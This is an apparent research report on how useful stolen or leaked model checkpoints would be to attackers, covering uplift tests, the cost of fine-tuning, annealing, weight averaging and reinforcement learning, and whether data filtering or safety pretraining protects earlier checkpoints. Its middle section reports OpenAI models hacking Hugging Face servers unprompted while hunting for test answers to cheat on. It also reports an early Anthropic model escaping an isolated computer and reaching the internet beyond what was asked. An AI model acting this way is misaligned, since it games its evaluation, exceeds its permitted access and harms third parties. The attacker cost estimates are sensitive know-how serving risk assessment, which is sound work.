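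Helpful-only results are probably the best available guide to what a checkpoint can do if it is stolen late in post-training, before the safety training has taken effect. For earlier checkpoints, they are closer to an upper limit, because the developer tests a helpful-only version when most of the model's other training is complete.

### Which differences matter for which harms

How much reliability matters depends on whether the user can recognise a failure and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

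1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. An unreliable model can therefore be very useful to someone who can easily tell good output from bad, but it is much less useful when the user can't tell the difference or when a single failure has serious consequences.

The easiest misuse of a checkpoint is producing text in bulk, such as spam, fake reviews or abusive messages. The task needs no rare knowledge, base models imitate styles well, and the operator can discard bad output. The released version falls short mainly because it refuses such requests, so an early checkpoint could work about as well as a helpful-only one, though this is an inference. The marginal risk is small because public models can already write this kind of text.

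Running a whole influence campaign is more demanding because the operator has to acquire accounts, replace banned ones and adapt when the plan changes. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign, even given the helpful-only version's scores.

Technical help with weapons depends much more on the checkpoint's ability. A novice usually can't spot a wrong answer, and testing it by experiment may waste weeks, so sampling many answers doesn't help much. An expert can filter out mistakes but needs knowledge that is harder to find, and recent models have a lot of it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, human experts averaged 22%, the later GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 52%, and the best Opus 5 version scored 59%.

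A model that can answer such questions may still be unable to help someone build a weapon. An uplift trial tests this more directly by comparing a group that works with a model to a control group that works without it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with one group using a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic ran no uplift trial for Opus 5, saying the model was no more capable overall than earlier ones. Nobody seems to have published an uplift trial with a base model or a pretraining checkpoint, so the claim that these could help with weapons rests on their knowledge scores alone.

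Long autonomous cyber operations need all three qualities, and reliability is usually the hardest to get. An attacker can practise on a private copy of the target's software, where failed attempts matter little, but a clumsy attempt on a live network may alert the defenders. The model also has to keep track of what it has learned over hours or days, so a copy that can take in only 8,000 tokens won't work unless other software manages its notes. A mid-pretraining checkpoint is therefore much less suited to this work than to writing text, but a late one may be very well suited, as an accident in July 2026 showed.

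### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. In its first statement, OpenAI said that all the models involved had "reduced cyber refusals" so that testers could see what they could do.

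The models attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while searching for answers to cheat on the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. The wider activity also reached OpenAI's internal systems and went on for more than a week before OpenAI's security monitoring led staff to it.

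The models ran on OpenAI's own computers, and no weights were stolen. The incident shows that a version the public never had could carry out a long and complicated intrusion against a company. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the target was a working business with its own defences.

The evidence applies only to late checkpoints, because the research model had been through extensive reinforcement learning, which a base model lacks. The agents also used a very large amount of compute and shared their discoveries, so a thief with the same weights but only a few chips might achieve far less.

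OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Those protections are not part of the weights, so someone running a stolen copy could leave them out.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed after the incident that their models had hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing, Axios reports. In *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, Metz describes an earlier case in which a researcher urged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated computer. The model escaped and then gained broad access to the internet, which the researcher had not asked it to do. OpenAI wrote in September, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the July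 breach was still the most severe activity of its kind that it had found.

### Is an unpolished model any use to an attacker?

A pretraining checkpoint seems to be a poor tool for most attackers and most purposes. It rambles, drifts off topic and needs expensive hardware, while anyone can download an open-weight model that follows instructions well. Someone who wants a phishing email, for example, has no reason to struggle with a half-trained model.

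A checkpoint's poor answers to direct questions can understate what it can do. Wang and colleagues tested five base models, which averaged 2.2 to 3.1 out of 5 when asked directly. Adding examples to the prompt raised each model's average by more than a point. A tester who asks a question without examples, gets nonsense and concludes that the model is harmless has mostly measured the effect of the prompt's format. This is why public test scores for base models usually come from prompts with examples.

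Better prompting can bring out knowledge the model already has, but it can't replace reinforcement learning. Anthropic describes drawing the greatest scientific benefit from a model as "challenging and error-prone" even for expert researchers. This difficulty is a reason for developers to be cautious about low scores on their own tests, but an attacker would face it too, probably with less experience.

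The objection fails most clearly when a skilled group steals an unreleased model from a leading developer. The stolen copy may contain more knowledge than any public model, and the group can afford the hardware and can train the copy further if prompting isn't enough. A copy from late in post-training may not need further training.

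## What does further training add to a checkpoint, and what does it cost?

Anyone who has a checkpoint's weights can keep training it, and the cheaper kinds of training improve it a lot for what they cost. All the fine-tuning for a study of a small model costs about $2,000 in computing. A short anneal of a 400-billion-parameter model costs tens of thousands of dollars, and completing its pretraining costs more than a million. The measurements all come from harmless tasks, and none of the researchers were trying to finish a leaked or stolen model, so any conclusions about attackers have to be inferred from their results.

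### Is the latest checkpoint the best one to fine-tune?

A base model usually improves as pretraining goes on, but *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that the latest checkpoint is not always the best one to fine-tune. The team took six public checkpoints from each of three open models: OLMo-1B (about 1 billion parameters), OLMo-2-7B and Amber (7 billion each). The OLMo-1B checkpoints ranged from about 40 billion to 3.1 trillion training tokens. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on two collections of instructions with good answers, and on a third that teaches a model to answer questions about pictures.

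For each checkpoint, the team tried several learning rates and kept the one that best served the purpose of the fine-tuning. They then used a larger language model to judge how well the models followed instructions, and ran standard tests of reasoning, knowledge and common sense.

The OLMo-1B base model improved throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning on 180,000 instructions and responses from Anthropic, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the losses were only a few per cent.

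The decline didn't appear in every skill or model. When the team taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about pictures, that skill did not decline with more pretraining, although scores on some of the general tests fell. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo models showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They added the same amount of random noise to each finished model's weights and measured how much worse it became at predicting text. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. More pretraining therefore makes a model better but more fragile, and past some point the extra fragility outweighs the improvement.

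Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximation for the damage:

rise in loss on ordinary text ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature

Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from where pretraining left them. If a longer-trained model has twice the curvature, the same fine-tuning does twice the damage. Moving the weights about 30% less cancels this out, but the model may then learn less of the new task. This approximation works only for small changes. When Springer and colleagues moved the weights further, the damage was much larger than the approximation predicts.

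A person who wants a model for one narrow purpose may not mind this damage. With the learning rate tuned for each task, the longest-trained small models lost general ability after fine-tuning on mathematics or code, but their performance on the mathematics and code didn't get worse. Performance did get worse on two of the classification tasks, so narrow fine-tuning doesn't always avoid the effect.

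### Replications and rebuttals

Later researchers have reproduced the decline and found ways to avoid it. Watts and colleagues did more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments on models with 20 to 150 million parameters. The models they trained in the standard way also became more fragile as they were trained on more tokens.

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, returned to OLMo-1B and saw the same decline in later checkpoints with ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the decline disappeared when they mixed some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, either throughout or in a proportion that shrank to zero. On one of the two instruction collections, the best result came from the final checkpoint, supposedly the most overtrained. The decline therefore depends partly on how people fine-tune the model.

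Springer and colleagues point out a confound in their original result. OLMo-1B's learning rate fell during pretraining, so its later checkpoints had trained for longer and at a lower learning rate. Either difference could explain their fragility.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attributed more of the problem to the learning rate. They examined models whose developers had kept the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. In one of these, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant, then rose steeply once the rate began to fall. The damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

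There is a theoretical reason to expect this. In simple forms of training, curvature rises until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, because higher curvature makes the updates unstable. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak would let the curvature grow up to tenfold. Nobody has proved that large language models follow this rule, and Rofin and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Learning rates also can't fully explain the fragility, since Springer and colleagues annealed all their small models fully and still found that the longer-trained ones were more fragile.

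Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested annealing most directly, in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, with and without a final anneal, then fine-tuned them all on the same instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The table compares the model that was never annealed with the best annealed model on each measure.

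| Model without an anneal | Loss before fine-tuning | Test average before fine-tuning | Test average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 higher | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.127 higher | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |

The un-annealed models did worse than the annealed ones before fine-tuning and slightly better after it. The pattern held when the team added a mid-training stage. The 8-billion-parameter model that was never annealed scored 2.5 points higher than one annealed only during mid-training. The differences are modest, and the tests covered instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness, so they are weak evidence about performance on long technical tasks.

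### What this means for an attacker choosing between checkpoints

A much earlier checkpoint of a large model is unlikely to be a better starting point for fine-tuning than a late one. OLMo-1B's decline began at about 2,500 training tokens per parameter, whereas a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has only about 214. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, most large models are far below that point, although no one has tested this at that scale. An attacker who encountered the decline could also reduce it by lowering the learning rate or mixing in ordinary text.

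The choice between a checkpoint from just before the anneal and the finished base model is closer. Someone who wants to use the model as it is would prefer the finished one, but someone who plans to fine-tune it might do as well or slightly better with the earlier checkpoint. This suggests that the last checkpoints before annealing need about as much protection as the finished base model, even if their test scores are clearly lower.

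Fragility also affects compression, which an attacker with limited hardware might need. Watts and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with a method designed to find low-curvature solutions. Compared with the standard method, the model lost 31% less ability after fine-tuning on mathematics and 40% less after its weights were compressed to 4 bits each. Developers have good reason to adopt such methods because their own post-training would work better. The methods would probably also make a stolen copy easier to adapt. However, the team didn't study misuse, and harmful fine-tuning may meet some resistance that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't.

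### Abilities that show only after fine-tuning

A checkpoint can score no better than chance on a task and still have learned most of what the task requires. Sun and Dredze (2024) showed this in *Amuro & Char*, using checkpoints from across the pretraining of OLMo-1B. They tested each checkpoint with four examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned copies of it on tasks such as summarising news and judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 6,000 training examples per task.

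On some tasks, such as choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage, the base model improved early in pretraining and then levelled off. Fine-tuning did not improve those scores, even for early checkpoints that were still bad at the task. On other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the base model's score stayed flat throughout pretraining, but fine-tuning raised it sharply at every checkpoint.

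In the second group, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones after fine-tuning, although they had scored the same before it. All were fine-tuned on the same 6,000 examples, so the difference must have come from pretraining. The models had been learning something useful that the prompts didn't bring out. This hidden improvement continued until about step 424,000 (about 1.8 trillion tokens), a little over halfway through the run.

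In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints and found that abilities appeared in weaker models than they do with prompting alone. In some cases, they could use the results to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have an ability when prompted. A checkpoint that improves sharply with fine-tuning may therefore be close to showing the ability without fine-tuning.

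A low score on a prompted test is weak evidence that a checkpoint is safe. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on the task and testing it again gives a better estimate of its risk. Some developers run worst-case fine-tuning tests on finished models for this reason. If only one checkpoint is available, though, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from ability the checkpoint already had and how much from the new examples.

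Fine-tuning didn't fix early checkpoints' poor performance on tasks that models learn during pretraining, which suggests that a few thousand examples mostly teach a model to use abilities it already has. They probably can't replace a large body of missing specialist knowledge. Fine-tuning can also damage other skills. When Sun and Dredze fine-tuned checkpoints on tasks that require choosing a label, the checkpoints' scores on writing tasks fell by an average of 61%. Fine-tuning on writing tasks barely changed the labelling scores.

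The whole study needed only two Nvidia A100 chips and about 1,100 GPU-hours. It would have cost about $2,200 at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses to estimate its own training costs. The model was small, and larger ones cost more, but a private individual can afford fine-tuning.

### Finishing pretraining early

A developer can end pretraining after any number of tokens by lowering the learning rate, which produces a finished base model, though a weaker one than a longer run would have produced. This was harder until a few years ago, because most developers used a schedule that lowered the learning rate gradually over the whole run. They had to choose the run's length in advance, and a checkpoint from the middle had gone through only part of the planned decrease.

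*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele et al., 2024) tested a simpler schedule, mostly on small models. It kept the learning rate constant and lowered it only over the last 10 to 20% of the steps, and the results matched those of the older schedule. With this approach, anyone who holds a checkpoint from the constant phase can turn it into a finished model by adding only the short final phase. Arcee AI's Trinity-Large-TrueBase and the public pretraining checkpoints of the largest K2-Horizon model all come from such a constant phase.

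Yano and colleagues compared runs that differed only in whether they had a final anneal, and found that the anneal lowered the loss by between 0.06 and 0.11. Under the Chinchilla formula, a half-trained 70-billion-parameter model has a loss about 0.009 higher than a fully trained one. The two figures come from different models and different text, so they aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gap in loss between a mid-run checkpoint and the finished base model probably comes from the missing anneal, which takes far less compute than the rest of the missing training.

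An outsider who annealed a checkpoint on ordinary web text would probably lower its loss but miss most of the gains in mathematics and code, because those gains depend on the data used.

It's not clear how long the final phase has to be. The Olmo 3 team used 100 billion tokens for each mid-training run, which is about 1% of what TrueBase had already trained on. A phase of 10% would take about a trillion tokens. In tests on a 60-million-parameter model, Watts and colleagues got the lowest loss by annealing over the last 20% of training, but the model was easier to fine-tune afterwards when the anneal took only 5%, the shortest they tried. An attacker interested mainly in fine-tuning could perhaps use a very short anneal or skip it.

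### Averaging checkpoints

Averaging the weights of several un-annealed checkpoints from the same stretch of training is a substitute for annealing that takes even less compute. Each checkpoint misses a good solution in a somewhat different direction, so averaging cancels out part of the error. If the errors were completely independent, an average of ten checkpoints would have a tenth of the variance of a single one. In practice, neighbouring checkpoints share some of their errors, so the benefit is smaller.

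In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, averaged checkpoints saved while the learning rate was constant. Compared with a single checkpoint, averaging raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion parameters and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion. The averaged models performed about as well as annealed ones, and the researchers proposed using them to predict the result of an anneal before running it.

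Averaging involves no training, so it needs no training data and hardly any computing, but it does need more than one checkpoint. A thief who copies a folder of checkpoints could therefore end up with a better model than a thief who copies a single file, even if none of the files is very good by itself. This is an inference from the ByteDance result, but developers already rely on the same effect, as the K2-Horizon team did before mid-training.

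### How much reinforcement learning adds

Annealing and averaging produce a better base model, but they don't give it the practice in long reasoning that makes recent final models so much stronger. An outsider who wanted to add that would need reinforcement learning or a large collection of worked answers from a model that already reasons well.

The best-known measurement comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek described in January 2025. The company applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without first showing it examples of worked reasoning. The model attempted problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and a program rewarded it for correct final answers and for setting out its reasoning in the right format.

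Further training raised the share of problems DeepSeek's model solved on a single attempt from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the result to 86.7%. The model's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added other training stages to make the public version.

DeepSeek later reported that training R1-Zero cost about $202,000 and took 101,000 GPU-hours, under 4% of the 2.8 million GPU-hours it reported for training DeepSeek-V3. The R1-Zero figures cover the successful run and exclude salaries, failed experiments and the preparation of training problems, so a newcomer would probably spend more.

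Newer projects have spent similar amounts on a single training stage. The extra reinforcement learning behind Olmo 3.1 Think 32B took about 113,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $226,000 at DeepSeek's price. This produced a further improvement after the first large jump. On a very small model such as Olmicro, the first jump can cost much less.

These projects all started from finished base models or later versions, so they don't show how well reinforcement learning would work on a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining. Reinforcement learning depends on the model sometimes succeeding, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. A model that succeeds on 15.6% of attempts, as DeepSeek-V3-Base did on AIME, has a 93% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts at a problem. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance is under 2%, and nearly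 all of the computation is wasted.

Rofin and colleagues note that developers usually fine-tune a model on instructions before reinforcement learning because the model may not otherwise get a reliable signal to learn from. An early checkpoint might first need instruction fine-tuning, easier problems or more pretraining. TrueBase solved 27% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, so at least one real mid-pretraining checkpoint can probably get a reliable signal in mathematics.

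Reinforcement learning also needs a quick way to grade answers. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code thousands of times an hour, but it can't check whether a laboratory procedure works. It is therefore much easier to improve a model's skill in mathematics and software than in practical biology or chemistry. For the same reason, reinforcement learning would probably make a checkpoint more useful for hacking than for weapons work.

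### What it would cost to finish Trinity Large

Arcee AI has published enough about its Trinity Large model to estimate the price of finishing a real checkpoint's training. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* reports that pretraining on 17 trillion tokens took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips.

2,048 chips × 33 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.62 million GPU-hours

TrueBase had trained on 10 trillion of those tokens, which leaves 7 trillion.

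1.62 million × 7/17 ≈ 0.67 million GPU-hours

This assumes that every token took the same time. Sirovatka and colleagues increased the number of tokens per step after 4.9 trillion to speed up the run, and a later software update made it about 5% faster. The last 7 trillion tokens therefore probably took somewhat less time than this assumption implies.

Arcee AI hasn't published what it paid per GPU-hour to pretrain Trinity Large, but two figures give a rough range. DeepSeek's $2 per GPU-hour is probably too low, because it is for the H800, an older and slower chip than the B300. Arcee spent $20 million on computing, salaries, data and storage for four models. Dividing that whole sum by the GPU-hours used to pretrain Trinity Large gives $12.33 per GPU-hour, which is certainly too high for the computing alone.

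The table shows the cost of three amounts of further training at both prices. It also shows how long each would take on 128 chips, the number Sirovatka and colleagues split each copy of the model across. These times assume that 128 chips would run as efficiently as the researchers' cluster.

| Further training of TrueBase | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour | Cost at $12.33 per hour | Time on 128 chips |
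|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short anneal, 100 billion tokens | 9,500 | $19,000 | $118,000 | 3 days |
| Longer anneal, 1 trillion tokens | 95,000 | $191,000 | $1.2 million | 1 month |
| All the remaining pretraining, 7 trillion tokens | 668,000 | $1.3 million | $8.2 million | 7 months |

Fine-tuning costs far less. At the same speed, 100 million tokens would take about 10 GPU-hours. A less experienced team with a less efficient set-up might need ten times as many, but that would still cost only about $200 to $1,200. Finding enough chips to hold the model is harder. A full checkpoint with a standard optimiser takes up 14 bytes per parameter, so training a model of this size needs about 5.6 terabytes of memory before it processes any text. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need much less memory.

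All these figures are for runs that work the first time. They are also for a model that is cheap to train for its size, because only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters are active for each token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would cost many times more per token to train.

### Who could afford it

The next table gives a rough judgement of which groups could pay for each kind of training on a checkpoint like TrueBase. It combines the costs above with general assumptions about budgets, and nobody has measured what these groups would spend.

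| Who | Fine-tuning | Short anneal | All the remaining pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Yes, on rented chips | A few wealthy or well-connected people | No |
| Criminal group | Yes | Yes, if well funded | Possible for the richest, but a poor investment |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a company with AI funding |
| State | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company can afford the entire project, since Arcee AI paid for all of it with a $20 million budget that it describes as small compared with what the leading developers spend. A criminal group with a few million dollars could in theory pay for the remaining pretraining, but it would have little reason to, since Arcee AI gives away the finished base model. Paying would make sense only for a checkpoint with abilities that no public model has.

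Besides money, an attacker needs suitable training data. Fine-tuning takes a few thousand good examples of the task. These are easy to find for ordinary work such as summarising text, but someone without expertise may be unable to write or check examples of specialised technical work. An anneal needs billions of tokens of good general text, which public collections can supply. Yano and colleagues, for instance, used pretraining and mid-training collections released by the makers of OLMo.

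The data for the remaining pretraining would be much harder to match. The company DatologyAI prepared Trinity Large's data, including more than 8 trillion tokens that language models had written, mostly by rephrasing selected web pages. The shift towards technical data also came after TrueBase. An outsider with 7 trillion tokens of ordinary web text could finish the run, but the resulting model would probably be weaker than Arcee AI's, especially in technical subjects.

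A long run also takes skill. Sirovatka and colleagues' first attempts were unstable, and they had to change how the model distributes work among its parts. Their chips were new and sometimes failed, though firmware updates made this less common. Some versions of the training software didn't fully support the chips, and later ones ran more slowly, so the team had to search for one that worked well. They kept spare machines ready and set an alarm for when three minutes passed without a completed step. A group that had stolen the weights but not the training code would have to solve such problems for a model it hadn't designed.

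An experienced company or a state could probably manage, especially since the team built its system on a publicly available training framework. An anneal would be more realistic for a small group because it might last only days and a failed attempt would cost less. Fine-tuning is easier still, and people routinely do it on downloaded models.

Few people own even 128 chips of this kind, so most would have to rent them. A provider is more likely to question a seven-month contract for a large cluster than a few hours' use of one machine. States and large companies can avoid this scrutiny by using their own data centres.

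For a state, the main attraction of a stolen checkpoint might be the work already done. A copy like TrueBase has been through 10/17 (about 59%) of its pretraining, and has learned from data that the state may not have. If a leading developer's run used 50 times as much computing as Trinity Large and had the same share left, completing it would cost between about $67 million and $410 million at the two prices above, which only states and the largest companies could consider. Fine-tuning would remain affordable to many more people, because its cost depends on the size of the model and the new dataset, not on the length of the original run.

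## Do safeguards built in during training protect earlier checkpoints?

A safeguard protects only the checkpoints that a developer saves after introducing it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can protect every checkpoint if it starts at the first training step. Refusal training and unlearning come near the end of training, so they protect very few. Researchers have measured how well these safeguards work in finished models, but the account given here of earlier checkpoints is mostly an inference from how training works.

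Training builds up a model's weights one update at a time:

weights at step t = starting weights + sum of the updates from steps 1 to t

A safeguard that begins at training step s changes only the updates from that step onwards, so any checkpoint saved before step s is identical to what it would have been without the safeguard.

| Safeguard | When it usually begins | Checkpoints that lack it |
|---|---|---|
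| Filtering of pretraining data | Before the first step | None, if the filter covers all the data |
| Safety material mixed into pretraining | At a point in pretraining that the developer chooses | All those from before that point |
| Refusal training | During post-training | The base model and everything before it, plus the earliest post-training checkpoints |
| Unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge) | After most other training | Every earlier copy |

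### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test of filtering training data in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of general web text, followed by a 50-billion-token annealing mixture with more science and instructions. They trained one model on all of this data. For the others, they removed documents related to biological weapons and repeated a little of the remaining text to make up the difference.

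The team flagged any document that contained at least two of about 6,000 specialist terms. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents. Their weak filter treated the pretraining data the same way, but in the annealing data it used a small classifier to keep the harmless flagged documents, so it removed only 5.0%. Filtering added less than 1% to training compute.

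The team used the biology questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, to measure what the models had learned. These questions cover background knowledge for biological weapons but leave out the most dangerous details. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the original test, so the team dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the options, so the model has to rate each possible answer separately. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

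| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. On the multiple-choice version, they lost only 40 to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may be skill at multiple-choice tests, which would explain why it disappeared when the team hid the options. EleutherAI's plain-language summary, *Deep Ignorance*, describes the best results as near chance, but that is true only of the version with hidden options. Scores on general tests barely changed, even though the filters had removed a good deal of harmless biology.

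The unfiltered model had limited knowledge to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions. The team limited training to save money for more experiments, so their results provide little evidence of how well filtering would work on a much larger model.

### How well the filtering survives further training

Someone who has the weights can try to teach a filtered model the material that was removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their finished models on scientific papers about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Safeguards that other researchers had added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps.

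Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up. The same training didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, because those models had never learned most of the knowledge that circuit breaking had left hidden in the weights.

The filtered model's scores rose after further training. Co-author Stephen Casper therefore went too far when he said, in a University of Oxford announcement, that even after such training the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". EleutherAI more carefully calls the result resistance and says filtering shouldn't be expected to withstand unlimited training on good data.

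The test was small in absolute terms, since its 300 million tokens were less than a thousandth of what each model had originally trained on. In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) concede that anyone able to run a short fine-tuning job could run a longer one for little extra money. They expect getting good data to be harder, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. They add that nobody yet understands how the effort of collecting such data relates to what a model learns from it.

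### What filtering means for earlier checkpoints

If the developer filters the training data from the first step, no checkpoint can contain knowledge that only the removed documents would have supplied. Any filter misses some documents, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that their list of terms caught about 98% of the relevant ones in a labelled test set. The longer a model trains, the more of the missed documents it encounters, so earlier checkpoints may know slightly less about the filtered subject than the final model.

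This argument is strong, but the team tested only finished models. They published checkpoints from the end of pretraining, before annealing, with and without filtering. Anyone could test the argument by running the same biology questions on those checkpoints.

The effect of filtering only part of training is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of strict and lenient filtering in pretraining and annealing. Multiple-choice scores ranged from 34.0% to 36.8%, and scores with the options hidden from 24.4% to 26.8%, so relaxing the filter in one stage made little difference. But all four models had some filtering in both stages, and the team reported no result for a model with filtering in only one.

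Leaving the annealing data unfiltered would probably undo part of the benefit, because about 30% of that mixture was academic text. The weak filter removed 5% of the annealing documents. If these were of average length, they contained roughly 2.5 billion tokens, several times as many as the fine-tuning test used. Models would probably learn less per token from the removed documents, though. In a separate test, they learned less from the removed documents that the classifier rated most relevant than from the scientific papers.

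If a developer starts filtering out dangerous material halfway through pretraining, the halfway checkpoint has already learned from it. The final model may forget some of that knowledge during the rest of the run, so the earlier checkpoint could retain more knowledge of the subject than the final model, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

Filtering also covers only the data the developer trained on. A partly trained model often needs an anneal or more pretraining before it is much use, and whoever holds it chooses the data for that training. A short anneal of 100 billion tokens would be more than 300 times as long as the team's fine-tuning test. Ordinary, unfiltered text would reintroduce some of the removed material, even if the person wasn't looking for it. How much the model would relearn is unknown. The Wikipedia result suggests that text with little on the subject does not weaken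 the protection, but a broad web collection contains more on the subject than Wikipedia does.

### Mixing safety material into pretraining

Instead of filtering out all dangerous material so that a model never learns it, developers can keep some and teach the model that it is dangerous. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied when this teaching should begin, using models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens.

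To create the safety material, the team had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to keep the useful facts and explain the risks. The language model turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In some runs, the team also inserted a tag into harmful passages so that the model being trained would learn to associate the tag with harmful content.

The team introduced this material to three models at different points: at the start, after 20% of training and after 60%. The two later models trained only on text that a classifier had judged safe until the material was introduced. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout. The team then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests under ordinary decoding, which picks each token at random from the few most likely options.

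| Safety material begins | Tokens before it begins | Base model under ordinary decoding | Average on ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | In between | 37.2% |
| After 20% of training | 120 billion | Among the safest | 36.7% |
| After 60% of training | 360 billion | Among the safest | 35.6% |
| Never | – | Least safe | 36.1% |

The ranking was similar after instruction training. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens the effects of safety training, the model that had started at 20% was the safest. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may need a grasp of language and general knowledge before it can learn well from safety training.

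How well a checkpoint is protected depends heavily on when the safety material begins. In the run that introduces it at 60% of training, a copy saved at the halfway point, after 300 billion tokens, has received none. That copy has trained on the same kind of data as the model that never receives safety material, which was the least safe of the four. The team tested only finished models, so the half-trained copy's behaviour has to be inferred. It would still have the benefit of safe-only data, but in this experiment that did not make a model refuse.

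The best schedule for the final model may therefore be a poor one for its checkpoints. If a developer kept 90 evenly spaced copies of a pretraining run, as the K2-Horizon team roughly did, introducing the safety material after 20% of training would leave 18 copies without it, and introducing it after 60% would leave 54. Introducing it from the start would cover all 90, but would make the final model somewhat less safe under ordinary decoding.

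Sam and colleagues did find one advantage to including safety material from the start of training. The model trained this way was usually the safest when they used a decoding method that drops any draft answer the model predicts will likely lead to the harmful-content tag. But anyone running a leaked or downloaded copy can leave this method out, so the results under ordinary decoding are the relevant ones for those copies.

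The models were small. Those that started receiving safety material earlier also received more of it in total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. However, safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of material, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

### Why safe-only data can help with knowledge but not behaviour

Sam and colleagues measured something different from *Deep Ignorance*, although their results seem at first to contradict each other. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien's team tested whether models knew specific scientific facts, and found that removing dangerous text from the training data made them safer. Sam's team tested whether models would go along with harmful requests, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe.

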